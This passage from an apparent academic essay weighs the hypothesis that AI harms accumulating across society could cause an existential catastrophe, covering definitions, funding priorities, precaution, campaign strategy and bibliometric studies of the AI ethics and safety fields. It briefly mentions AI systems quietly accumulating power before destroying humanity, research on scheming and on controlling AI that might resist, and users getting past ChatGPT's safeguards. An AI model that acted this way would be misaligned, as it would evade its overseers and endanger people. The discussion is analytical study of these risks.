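Here E(t₁) and E(t₂) are the expected values of humanity's future at each time, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. E(extinction) is the expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large, and Greaves suggests 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

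The two times can be any distance apart. Suppose humanity's prospects are worth 100 units at the start, extinction is worth nothing, and α is 50%. If the prospects lose two units a year, no single year's loss comes close to the threshold. After thirty years they have lost 60 units, so an existential catastrophe has occurred, although nobody could say on which day. Greaves's formula therefore shows that a precise definition does not require a decisive moment, although she does not discuss speed and leans towards a different definition, based on what the evidence supports rather than on objective chances.

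Somebody could still add suddenness as a condition. Greaves herself considers narrowing the definition, for instance by requiring the loss to be permanent, to focus attention on the cases that worry people most. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne go further and deny that "existential risk" has one correct meaning. They think definitions are more or less useful for particular purposes. Judging definitions by their usefulness is a sensible way to handle the complaint, but it doesn't favour Ord's wording. A definition that required suddenness would exclude a world dictatorship that consolidated its power over fifty years, and safety researchers have good reason to worry about that.

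Kasirzadeh keeps the usual definition of an existential catastrophe and changes only the explanation of how one could happen. A catastrophe that builds up gradually must therefore be as severe as a sudden one to count as existential.

### What "risk" means

The word "risk" is more likely to cause confusion than "catastrophe". Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. She mostly uses the causal sense, though she says the others may be equally valid. In that sense, disinformation can be called an existential risk if it might help cause a catastrophe. When risk means probability, disinformation is only something that might raise existential risk, perhaps by very little. A minister who confuses these two senses could make a fake video sound as dangerous as an engineered pandemic.

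In an example from Greaves, you help somebody across a road and, through an unforeseeable chain of effects, a totalitarian regime takes over the world a century later. On one simple definition, your good deed was an existential catastrophe because it caused the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", since nothing practical follows from it. But if a government funded work on anything that might conceivably lead to disaster, it could fund almost everything. Ord's term "risk factor" avoids the problem because it leads people to ask how much the factor contributes.

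The vocabulary has already begun to spread. Li and colleagues use "accumulative AI risk" for the harms of everyday chatbot use. They treat it as a separate category that deserves sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do", so they don't dilute existential risk themselves. But a legislator who read both papers would find the same adjective applied to bad habits and the end of civilisation.

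### Whether the contribution is large enough

Critics who object about priorities can accept the hypothesis for the sake of argument. Even if disinformation contributes to existential risk, for which the evidence is thin, its contribution may be too small for work on it to take priority over work on preventing loss of control. Hinton's ranking of the two threats gives this objection some support, though he was not replying to Kasirzadeh.

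A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar comparison. It guesses at a factor of ten between slower dangers of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe and a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. The guess concerns humans gradually losing control of society, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario is one in which society collapses.

The post also gives two possible reasons to work on control first. The first is that people may be able to deal with slow problems as they emerge. The second is that an aligned AI could be much wiser than human beings, who are often selfish and closed-minded, so solving alignment could also help people through many other difficulties.

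Neither consideration is decisive. The banks in Vredenburgh's example dealt with each shortfall as it emerged, which helped hide how weak the system had become. An aligned AI would help society only if the people directing it wanted it to. Banks that all relied on one lending model could share its mistakes, even if it did exactly what each of them intended.

Even a large difference in size between two risks would not settle where to spend money. In an invented example, disinformation adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, and a programme against it would halve that addition. Alignment research would cut a separate risk from 5% to 4.5%.

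| | Disinformation programme | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.1 points | 5% |
| Risk after | 0.05 points | 4.5% |
| Reduction | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| Cost | $10 million | $200 million |
| Reduction per $10 million | 0.05 points | 0.025 points |

The alignment research saves ten times as much but costs twenty times as much, so each dollar spent on the disinformation programme does twice as much good. If the two cost the same, each dollar spent on the alignment research would do ten times as much good.

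This result is sensitive to the estimate of how much disinformation adds to existential risk. The ranking changes if the contribution is below 0.05 points, half the original figure. If it were 0.04 points, for example, halving it would reduce the risk by 0.02 points, and alignment research would reduce risk more per dollar as well. Nobody can currently estimate the contribution to within a factor of ten, so a funder might do best to spend the first million on measuring it.

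Ranking first also doesn't mean a project should get most of the money. With $210 million, the funder could pay for both projects, and about 95% of the budget would go to alignment research even though the disinformation programme gave better value. Kasirzadeh asks safety researchers to give "equal attention" to how social risks compound, but her hypothesis doesn't support any particular share. Her claim that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one doesn't justify an equal share either, because two equally likely dangers can differ enormously in how much they cost to reduce.

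The hypothesis alone therefore does not determine how funders should rank programmes. It gives a funder who cares only about existential risk a reason to consider the disinformation programme, but she needs estimates of size, cost and effectiveness to decide how high to rank it. Safety researchers need the same estimates before they can dismiss the programme. They would also have to show that the money now goes to preventing catastrophe, which depends on how much of their field's research is about catastrophe.

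### Whether stopping AI progress would be enough

A safety researcher might answer that a separate category is unnecessary because anything that kept AI from becoming dangerously powerful would also deal with the slower harms. The best reason to doubt this comes from Vredenburgh's commentary on an article about AI "survival stories" by Cappelen and his co-authors.

One model of existential risk starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and describes four ways humanity might survive. Technical obstacles might keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau). People might ban its development (a cultural plateau). Powerful systems might have goals that fit human values. Or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these is enough in this model, so a world that reached a technical plateau would not need a ban.

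Vredenburgh objects that this holds only for decisive risks. She explains why by comparison with financial crises, which no single bank is powerful enough to cause by manipulating the world economy. The weakness lies in the system as a whole, and a ban on new financial products in 2005 would not have refilled the banks' reserves.

Even if AI models stopped improving tomorrow, courts, hospitals, armies and employers could spend the next twenty years installing existing ones. Each installation might be harmless on its own, but together they could make institutions depend on one another in ways nobody had tested. In Vredenburgh's account, the danger comes from how widely organisations use AI and how closely it connects them, without suitable safeguards. An end to technical progress would not limit how widely AI is used or how closely it connects organisations.

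The comparison also weakens the hope that an accident will alert people in time. Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban, much as accidents at nuclear power stations turned opinion against nuclear power. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risks. But a system that is losing resilience may absorb every shock until it reaches the tipping point, so there might be no accident big enough to change people's minds before the collapse.

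This supports Kasirzadeh's view that the two pathways need different safeguards, central control for the decisive pathway and distributed monitoring for the accumulative one. It also shows a weakness in the complaint about priorities, which treats the slower harms as a small part of one problem. A funder who pays only for alignment research may do nothing to reduce the risk from the accumulative pathway.

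In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the distinction but think their model can accommodate it, because they deliberately consider very long periods. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several hundred years, that world would never have been on a technical plateau by their definition, since its AI was powerful enough to cause extinction eventually. They also observe that a catastrophe can be both slow and sudden, as when AI systems quietly accumulate power for a long time and then destroy humanity all at once.

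The reply makes the model consistent but a technical plateau much harder to recognise. Engineers can measure whether models are still improving, but not whether today's models are too weak to ruin civilisation over the next three centuries, because that depends on what governments and companies do with them. Cappelen and colleagues' definition does cover both pathways, as they claim, and Vredenburgh is right that a halt in AI's abilities would not show that humanity was safe.

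### Judging each deployment separately

Kasirzadeh recommends precaution for risks that are hard to quantify, but Vredenburgh argues that precaution can easily fail here. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a decision-maker should not choose a policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh points out that nobody can apply the principle until someone decides how many choices to consider at once.

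Suppose a regulator refuses anything that adds one percentage point or more to the risk of an existential catastrophe. A hospital asks to install an AI system for scheduling operations. The system would add 0.002 percentage points, 1/500 of her limit, and patients would get treatment sooner, so she approves it. If she approves 1,000 systems like this, she adds two percentage points, twice her limit, even though each approval followed her rule.

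If she had considered all 1,000 systems together, the principle would have required her to stop. When she considers them one at a time, it probably requires her to say yes to each, because the benefits are real and the risk is tiny. The two approaches lead to opposite choices, so she can't pick one that satisfies both. Even if she knew she was close to the limit, Vredenburgh adds, the limit is probably vague, and one more system would not seem to make a difference. Vredenburgh therefore expects culture and politics to determine which approach governments take, and is pessimistic because of how governments have handled climate change.

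The same reasoning applies to decisive risks. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last and add very little to the chance of extinction, while the whole series adds a lot. So precaution has the same problem with accumulative risks as with the decisive risks that worry most safety researchers. A government that learned to judge AI systems as a group would be better prepared for both kinds of risk.

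Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this as a description of politics. They add that international rivalry makes matters worse, because a ban in Europe would do little if the United States and China carried on. But they believe an ideal decision-maker following the precautionary principle would at some point impose a ban.

They give two reasons. First, each year of development builds AI more deeply into society and makes it harder to remove, so the risk of a decision includes the risk of the later decisions it makes likely. Second, if every year adds to the total risk, the total will eventually exceed whatever level the principle allows. The accumulated risk then violates the principle, even if it is very difficult to tell when this happened.

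The first reason improves on the regulator's method. She should ask whether the hospital's system will lead other hospitals to install the same one, and whether doctors will forget how to manage without it. Her estimate would rise above 0.002 points, but it would also depend on guesses about what thousands of other people will do. The second reason is weaker. A total can rise every year and still level off below the limit. And if nobody can tell when the risk has passed the limit, a regulator cannot know when to act.

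Climate policy offers a partial solution. Governments can set a carbon budget, which fixes total emissions in advance, and count each new source against what remains. A regulator with a similar budget for AI risk could reject the five-hundredth system even if it were no more dangerous than the first. But setting this budget would require a unit for measuring risk and a defensible limit.

### Who could claim to be working on existential risk

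The practical complaint is about incentives. If governments accepted the accumulative hypothesis, a company that labelled AI-generated pictures could report this as work on existential risk. A ministry could fund lessons on spotting fake news and announce that it had acted to prevent human extinction. Both projects might be worthwhile, but they are much cheaper and less awkward than delaying a profitable model until someone shows that people can control it.

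Nobody seems to have published this objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, so it is a reconstruction of what a safety researcher might say. Forum discussions of gradual disempowerment include a similar dispute over whether that idea gives AI companies an excuse to neglect the danger of a takeover.

The suspicion is reasonable, particularly if people combine the hypothesis with the very broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, which counts any effort to reduce harm from AI and so could include a spam filter. But companies can also make safety claims that require little of them under a narrow definition. Häggström notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and went on racing to build more powerful systems. He describes this as "at least lip service" to safety. Signing required very little of them, and they didn't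 need a theory of accumulating harms to do it.

Some work also belongs under both headings. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, writing in December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had already found ways around its safeguards and could get it to produce racist slurs or instructions for making methamphetamine. Alexander thought that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared that AI would kill them had the same problem, which was that the leading companies did not know how to control their systems.

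He was right about that failure, but not every remedy for it would help both groups. A training method that made a model reliably follow its developers' instructions could be progress on control as well as on racism. A list of forbidden words would stop some slurs but teach developers nothing about controlling a more capable system. An outsider would have to know which kind of remedy a company had used to decide whether its work on racist output also counts as work on loss of control.

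Kasirzadeh's distinction between the pathways could make such claims easier to check. A regulator could require companies to report separately what they had done about loss of control and about harms that build up across society. Labels on pictures would count only under the second heading, so a company that had avoided the hardest problems would have an obvious gap in its report. If the regulator accepted one total for "existential risk", the labels would help to hide that gap.

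## The objection that present harms are treated as a means

Safety researchers may think that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis exaggerates the importance of present harms. AI ethics researchers may instead raise the instrumentalisation objection, which is that people who accept the hypothesis may care about harmful AI because of what it could lead to rather than because of the people it hurts.

### Instrumental and final reasons

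A reason to prevent a harm is final if it does not depend on any further goal, and instrumental if it does. If a faulty benefits program causes a family to lose its home, that is bad for the family and probably unjust, which is reason enough to fix the program. An instrumental reason to fix it might be that families who lose their benefits stop trusting the government, and a country copes badly with an epidemic when many people distrust the government. Swoboda and colleagues draw the same distinction between the instrumental and final goals of AI systems.

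Instrumental reasons are not wrong in themselves. A father who has his son vaccinated against measles protects both the boy and the baby next door, who is too young for the vaccine. If doctors discovered that vaccinated children could still pass the disease on, the father would no longer have a reason to vaccinate his son for the baby's sake, but he would still have a reason to do it for his son's.

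We can test support for work on present harms in the same way, by asking what reason to act on a harm would remain if researchers proved that it could never contribute to an existential catastrophe. The possibility is not far-fetched, because little evidence connects bias or surveillance with the collapse of civilisation.

### Four worries

One worry is that support for work on present harms would become conditional. Imagine that the director of a foundation that funds only work on existential risk reads Kasirzadeh and decides to fund a legal clinic for people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused benefits. Later, somebody runs the kind of simulation Kasirzadeh calls for and finds that these refusals have no effect on systemic resilience. The director no longer has a reason to fund the clinic and ends the grant, although the clinic's clients need a lawyer as much as ever. A funder who also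 wanted to help the clients would still have a reason to pay.

People who relied on the hypothesis alone would have no reason to act on some harms even today. In their 2023 article, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mention deepfake pornography, management software that cheats workers of their wages, and the often traumatic work of labelling data so that chatbots produce less toxic text. It is hard to see how any of these could bring down civilisation.

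The hypothesis could also change how people rank the harms that do qualify. Suppose one program halves the home care of 5,000 severely disabled people, while another makes small mistakes in the tax bills of 50 million. The first harms people much more severely, but the second probably does more to erode trust in the state. Someone ranking harms by their danger to civilisation might therefore fix the tax program first. A small or politically weak group can suffer terribly without endangering anyone else, so this ranking would tend to put such groups near the bottom, though many AI ethics researchers would put them near the top. If someone refuted the link between tax errors and collapse, the disabled people would move up the list even though their own situation had not changed.

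Finally, people whom AI has already harmed might find it harder to get a hearing. Normally they can complain by saying what happened to them, but if officials came to see AI harms mainly as contributions to a systemic risk, complainants might first have to show that their injury threatened everyone. Chen, drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, describes a comparable loss in criminal justice. Reformers who had little room to challenge punishment itself could often ask only whether officials searched, arrested and jailed people fairly. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly leave activists with technical audits to enforce, and no way to challenge how AI companies take people's data and labour. If the causal link between present harms and systemic risk were then refuted, people would still have reason to complain, but they might be worse off, because they could no longer present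 their injury as a threat to everyone and officials might have stopped listening to other complaints.

### What the critics were attacking

The best-known critics have raised similar worries, but about talk of existential risk in general. Bender and Hanna's article appeared in August 2023, five months before Kasirzadeh's preprint. They wanted research and policy to "keep the focus on not using this technology to hurt people", which plainly treats avoiding harm to people as a final reason. Their main complaint was that companies direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. That complaint does not apply well to Kasirzadeh, because her scenario includes surveillance and discriminatory profiling, and Bender and Hanna put wrongful arrests and surveillance first on their list of real dangers.

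DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a 2024 paper by Gebru, DAIR's founder, and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL combines the initials of seven ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence and have roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They accuse people who hold these ideologies of using the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. So they are criticizing the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, which plays no part in the accumulative hypothesis.

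Their point about accountability does apply to the accumulative hypothesis, though. If the police arrest the wrong man because of a face-recognition program, he can blame the police and the company that sold them the program. If the company described the mistake as one of thousands of small pressures on systemic resilience, that would suggest nobody in particular had to answer for it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on who is accountable. They too argue against a preoccupation with general intelligence and longtermism.

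Gebru and Bender published *Stochastic Parrots* at FAccT in 2021, and Buolamwini and Gebru published their face-classification study at its first conference. Swoboda and colleagues criticise Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* for moving between lethal weapons, fatal outcomes for individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. This would be a serious confusion in an estimate of extinction risk, but it is a smaller fault in a book about harm to people, since all three involve such harm.

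None of these critics discusses the accumulative hypothesis in the statements described here. The warning closest to the instrumentalisation objection comes from Kasirzadeh herself, who notes with Gyevnár that when the two communities merely coexist, people can engage in "superficial co-optation", invoking the other side's concerns as cover while keeping their own methods and priorities. They do not name anyone who has done this.

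### Jobs and children before extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on campaigning, gives a practical example of what the critics fear. It advises people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI not to lead with extinction when they address the public. It recommends talking about harms that people can easily picture, above all to jobs and children, and then directing the public pressure towards laws that would also make a catastrophe less likely. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The other two work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and Blue State, a campaign agency.

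The main example is the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Public anger about such deaths could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply the same measures to more dangerous systems.

This advice does not depend on the accumulative hypothesis. Trippenbach and colleagues instead make a political connection, in which anger about present harms produces laws that help prevent a catastrophe. But like Kasirzadeh, they offer people worried about catastrophe an instrumental reason to address present harms.

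In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

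This method shows only how a message compares with the others on the list. Existential risk could come last even if many people found it compelling. Each theme also had only three messages, which is a small sample. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written message about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. People who find a message compelling also may not act on it. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

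A British trial supports the finding about extinction but not the recommended replacements. A technology entrepreneur describes it in a 2026 forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The Social Change Lab, a research organisation, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100, but jobs scored only 58 and harm to relationships 38. The American test did not include environmental harm, so the two studies don't show which message works best.

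The claim that laws against present harms will also protect people from catastrophe has much less support. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the effect is "not automatic" and depends on what campaigners and politicians do next. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, sounds more confident and concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change".

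### Honest emphasis or strategic use

Choosing a subject that matters to your audience is not dishonest. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about the patient's grandchildren instead of survival statistics. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, and they call the deaths of young people tragic. The measures they propose might also have protected some of those young people.

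Other parts of their advice are harder to defend as honest emphasis. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a vivid story can make a harm seem more frequent than it is. They then recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who followed this advice without giving the actual frequency would be relying on the audience to overestimate how common the harm is.

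The choice of harms is strategic too. None of the six themes in the message test was bias, disinformation or surveillance, and the paper says that stories of AI bias may seem abstract and far from daily life. They probably do to most people, but not to a woman whose job application a biased program has just rejected. Her case would be left out because it attracts too little support, whether or not it was connected to the collapse of society.

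The two kinds of reason can conflict, most clearly in the paper's discussion of age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that public pressure could stall at "shallow" measures such as age restrictions on chatbots, which might satisfy people without giving regulators any lasting powers. That would disappoint someone whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe, but for the parents of a lonely thirteen-year-old, an age limit that worked might be the most valuable part of the law.

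This use of present harms is strategic, and deliberately so by the paper's own account, but it need not involve deception. A mother who signs a petition for independent audits of chatbots is asking for something that could protect her child, and it matters little that the organiser is very worried about superintelligence. But she could reasonably feel misled if the organiser used a child's death to win support for a treaty on computer chips that would do nothing for children who use chatbots.

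The forum post is more open about strategy, but it does better in the refutation test because its author has a reason to continue if the hoped-for connection fails. He says that campaigners can find "strategically useful" allies among people who don't share their beliefs, such as residents fighting a data centre because of their water and electricity bills. But he adds that safer products for children, and a say for communities over what companies build nearby, would be worth winning even if they never led to control of the most advanced AI.

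### The regulator who hopes for an accident

Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who uses victims in a much worse way. He shares the view of Cappelen and his co-authors that an accident could bring about a ban. He fears AI but knows that no party is strong enough to pass a ban, so he interprets the safety rules loosely and waits for an accident to change people's minds. If one happens, he will have used the people it harms "as a mere means" to protect others. The phrase comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as a means to our ends.

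She contrasts him with a regulator who enforces the rules just as loosely because he wants economic growth. This second regulator may foresee accidents, but his plan doesn't depend on them. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm that you foresee as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not to intend that harm as your means. Vredenburgh says that people who accept this doctrine can conclude that the second regulator does not use the victims as a mere means, although he may still be reckless.

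The second regulator cannot count on a ban, though. The accident would have to be bad enough to make people demand a ban but not bad enough to threaten humanity, and nobody would be trying to cause such an accident. Vredenburgh concludes that if officials respect these moral limits, humanity's survival will largely depend on luck.

Her argument does not apply to most uses of the accumulative hypothesis. The first regulator wants the harm to happen because he expects it to make humanity safer. Kasirzadeh thinks present harms make humanity less safe, so anyone who agrees with her has a reason to prevent them. Helping people for an ulterior reason is also not the same as using them as a mere means. The foundation director who paid for the legal clinic had an impersonal motive, but her plan did not require anyone to suffer, and the clients got a lawyer.

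Some people who accept the hypothesis could still end up in the regulator's position. Researchers measuring how discrimination weakens resilience might leave a biased program running in one city so they could compare that city with another. A campaigner might oppose a quick repair because the scandal was winning support for a broader law. Trippenbach and colleagues do not recommend this, but someone who saw age limits as a distraction from better laws could be tempted. The researchers' and the campaigner's plans would both depend on the harm continuing, so Vredenburgh's objection would apply in full.

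### Which worries survive

An act can have two sufficient reasons. Lead pipes damage children's brains, which is enough reason for a city to replace them. If engineers add that the new pipes would also survive an earthquake, the children don't matter any less. Similarly, an AI ethics researcher can accept the accumulative hypothesis and still consider present harms enough reason for her work, which she would continue if someone refuted the hypothesis.

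This mostly answers the worry about conditional support. Support is still conditional for people who had no other reason to help, such as the foundation director, but she would have given the clinic nothing without the hypothesis. The danger is that the clinic comes to depend on her money, or that other donors leave because they think she has taken over.

Having two reasons to address present harms does not settle which harm to address first. Suppose an agency can repair only one program this year. On its scale for injury and injustice, the home-care program scores 10 and the tax program 4, so it would repair the home-care program. If it adds a score for danger to civilisation, 1 for home care and 9 for tax, the totals become 11 and 13. The agency would then repair the tax program, and the disabled people who rely on home care would have to wait, even though nobody at the agency has stopped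 caring about them.

One defence of the new order is that disabled people would probably be among the first to die if society collapsed, so they have more to gain than most from preventing it. This would justify making them wait if the score of 9 were well founded. At present, nobody could defend such a score, and an agency that used one would be accepting a known injury to disabled people in return for a benefit it had only guessed at.

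Kasirzadeh's hypothesis concerns how a catastrophe might come about. It contains no theory of why harms are bad, and she does not say that present harms matter only as contributors to catastrophe. In describing the effects of surveillance, she calls privacy "a cornerstone of individual freedom", which sounds like a reason to protect it for its own sake. She also notes that her focus on humanity does not reduce the moral significance of other sentient beings. She could likewise say that her focus on catastrophe does not reduce the moral significance of harms that never lead to collapse.

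The worry that some harms will be overlooked therefore applies to anyone who treats the hypothesis as a complete guide to which AI harms deserve attention, but not to the hypothesis itself. Kasirzadeh makes that mistake easier by proposing a single framework for governing AI risks without saying how it should handle harms that don't affect systemic resilience. Adding a sentence that guarantees those harms a place in the framework would help.

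Allies also do not need to share motives, as Stix and Maas argued about policies that people support for different reasons. Between 1832 and 1858, cholera killed tens of thousands of Londoners, many of them poor. In the hot summer of 1858, the smell of sewage in the Thames became unbearable and reached the new Houses of Parliament. Within weeks, members passed a law to fund a sewer system. The sewers protected poor families just as well as they would have if Parliament had acted out of compassion.

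But those families had been dying for a quarter of a century before the problem became unpleasant for the people in charge, so the worries about ranking and about who gets a hearing both remain. Shared policies can help people only if their suffering also threatens or inconveniences others. An office that handles complaints about AI could avoid this by asking only what happened to the person complaining and who was responsible, without estimating the effect on civilisation.

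## What the publication record shows about the two communities

If the accumulative hypothesis has begun to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety, the change should eventually show in what researchers publish and whom they work with. Between December 2025 and November 2026, three teams classified thousands of papers from the two communities, and a fourth questioned the researchers. They found little contact between the communities, although some of the most striking numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

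### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, contain terms from both lists.

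They then scored each author based on the author's papers and linked any two who had written together, leaving out people with only one paper. Their main result is that 83.1% of these links connect authors in the same community. If people chose co-authors regardless of field, and the two communities were about the same size, the figure would be about 50%.

This is good evidence of some separation, but the exact percentage is hard to interpret. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because the shared paper would have to be both. Every link between the communities therefore includes at least one author who has worked on both. These mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each of them to one side, since their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics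 (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups. Under that method, a researcher with three safety papers and two ethics papers would count as a safety researcher, and her links to safety colleagues would count as evidence of a divide.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two authors. Co-authors are one step apart, people who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the share was 21.5%, so the two communities are further apart than they would be by chance. The table shows the share of pairs connected within three, five and seven steps.

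| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than a randomly chosen ethics researcher. Much of the gap between mixed pairs and the average for same-community pairs exists because safety researchers are unusually well connected to one another. By seven steps, that gap is no longer statistically significant.

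They also find that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is 86.4% when the labels are shuffled, so it is weak evidence about the divide. A few prolific authors connect almost any two groups in the network. Roytburg and Miller call the connections fragile because the top 1% of authors lie on none of these paths once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so removing 100 removes all of them.

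Who counts as a safety researcher also matters. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences using a narrower definition of safety, centred on the misuse, misalignment and loss of control of highly capable systems. Of the papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, only 27.3% met this definition. Most of the others dealt with the reliability of narrower systems or with general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's safety community therefore probably includes many engineers who have no part in the dispute with AI ethics.

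Silva and Oduro also found that ethics researchers often publish at the conferences safety researchers use, but safety researchers rarely publish at ethics conferences. Of the ethics papers, 65.8% appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language, where safety researchers publish nearly all their work. Only 63 of 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the study. Bo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a survey of 93 researchers. Those in technical fields reported collaborating with other disciplines significantly less than researchers who study AI's social effects or governance did.

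### How often papers discuss the other field

Researchers can learn from people they never write with, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers in each field say about the other. They first posted their study in March 2026 and have since revised it. Kasirzadeh proposed the accumulative hypothesis and so is not a neutral observer.

The collection contains 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. About half come from the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT, whose papers are all included. The rest are safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). Papers that score at least 3 on both count as critical bridging, those that score high only on engagement as radical confrontation,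 and those that score high only on integration as compartmentalised coexistence.

Of the papers that could be classified, 95.4% score low on both measures and count as disengaged. The other 163 are classed as coexisting (72), bridging (59) or confronting (32).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other side, but a paper can get a low score just by being about something else. A researcher trying to stop a robot from knocking over vases has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in lending. To know whether 95.4% is high, we would need the same scores for two neighbouring fields whose researchers get along, such as computer vision and language processing.

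The label "coexistence" understates how closely these papers connect the two fields. To score 3 on integration, a paper must argue explicitly that a problem belongs to both ethics and safety. The coexisting and bridging papers together total 131, or 3.7% of those classified. Kasirzadeh asks people to see the problems as connected but doesn't require them to debate each other's positions, so this combined figure is the more useful one for judging the argument.

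The two fields also behave differently:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Coexist | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bridge | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confront | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Safety papers are more likely to bridge the two fields, but mainly because they mention the other field more often. Among papers that mention the other field, 4.8% of ethics papers and 5.4% of safety papers bridge the two.

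The two fields most often come into contact over whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, compared with roughly 10% of disengaged papers for each. Confronting papers also cover these subjects, often questioning whether a single system can reflect values that people disagree about. About 44% of both bridging and confronting papers discuss how to describe or prioritise catastrophic risks, so Kasirzadeh's hypothesis joined an argument that already connected the fields.

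The two communities do almost no technical work together. A fifth of disengaged papers deal with making models robust, for example against inputs designed to make them fail, but none of the bridging or confronting papers do. A language model also sorted the contents of the 163 papers into 15 themes. The rarest, discussed in only six papers, is that AI systems which are safe individually may still fail together, for instance because they share a component. Kasirzadeh most needs evidence on this possibility, because the accumulative hypothesis depends heavily on it, but very few of the researchers who connect the two fields are studying it.

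The classification is only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations where the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures don't measure independent agreement because the model's explanations had influenced the revised scores.

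They also checked every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had called disengaged. If 3% of all the disengaged papers belonged in other modes, that would add about 100 papers to the 163 in the rarer modes. Papers that connect the fields would still be rare, but the count of 59 bridging papers is only an estimate.

### What safety researchers publish about

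Most safety papers at the main conferences are not about catastrophe, though safety researchers who fear that work on present harms would dilute the focus on existential risk might expect them to be. Silva and Oduro found that the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Of all 2,182 safety papers, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling AI systems that might resist, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended.

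The 1.3% figure surely understates the field's interest in catastrophe. Some people study interpretability because they hope it will one day expose a dangerous system, and Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports. Still, a funder who pays for "AI safety" cannot assume that the money goes to preventing extinction. This weakens the dilution objection, because much published safety research is already only indirectly connected to existential risk.

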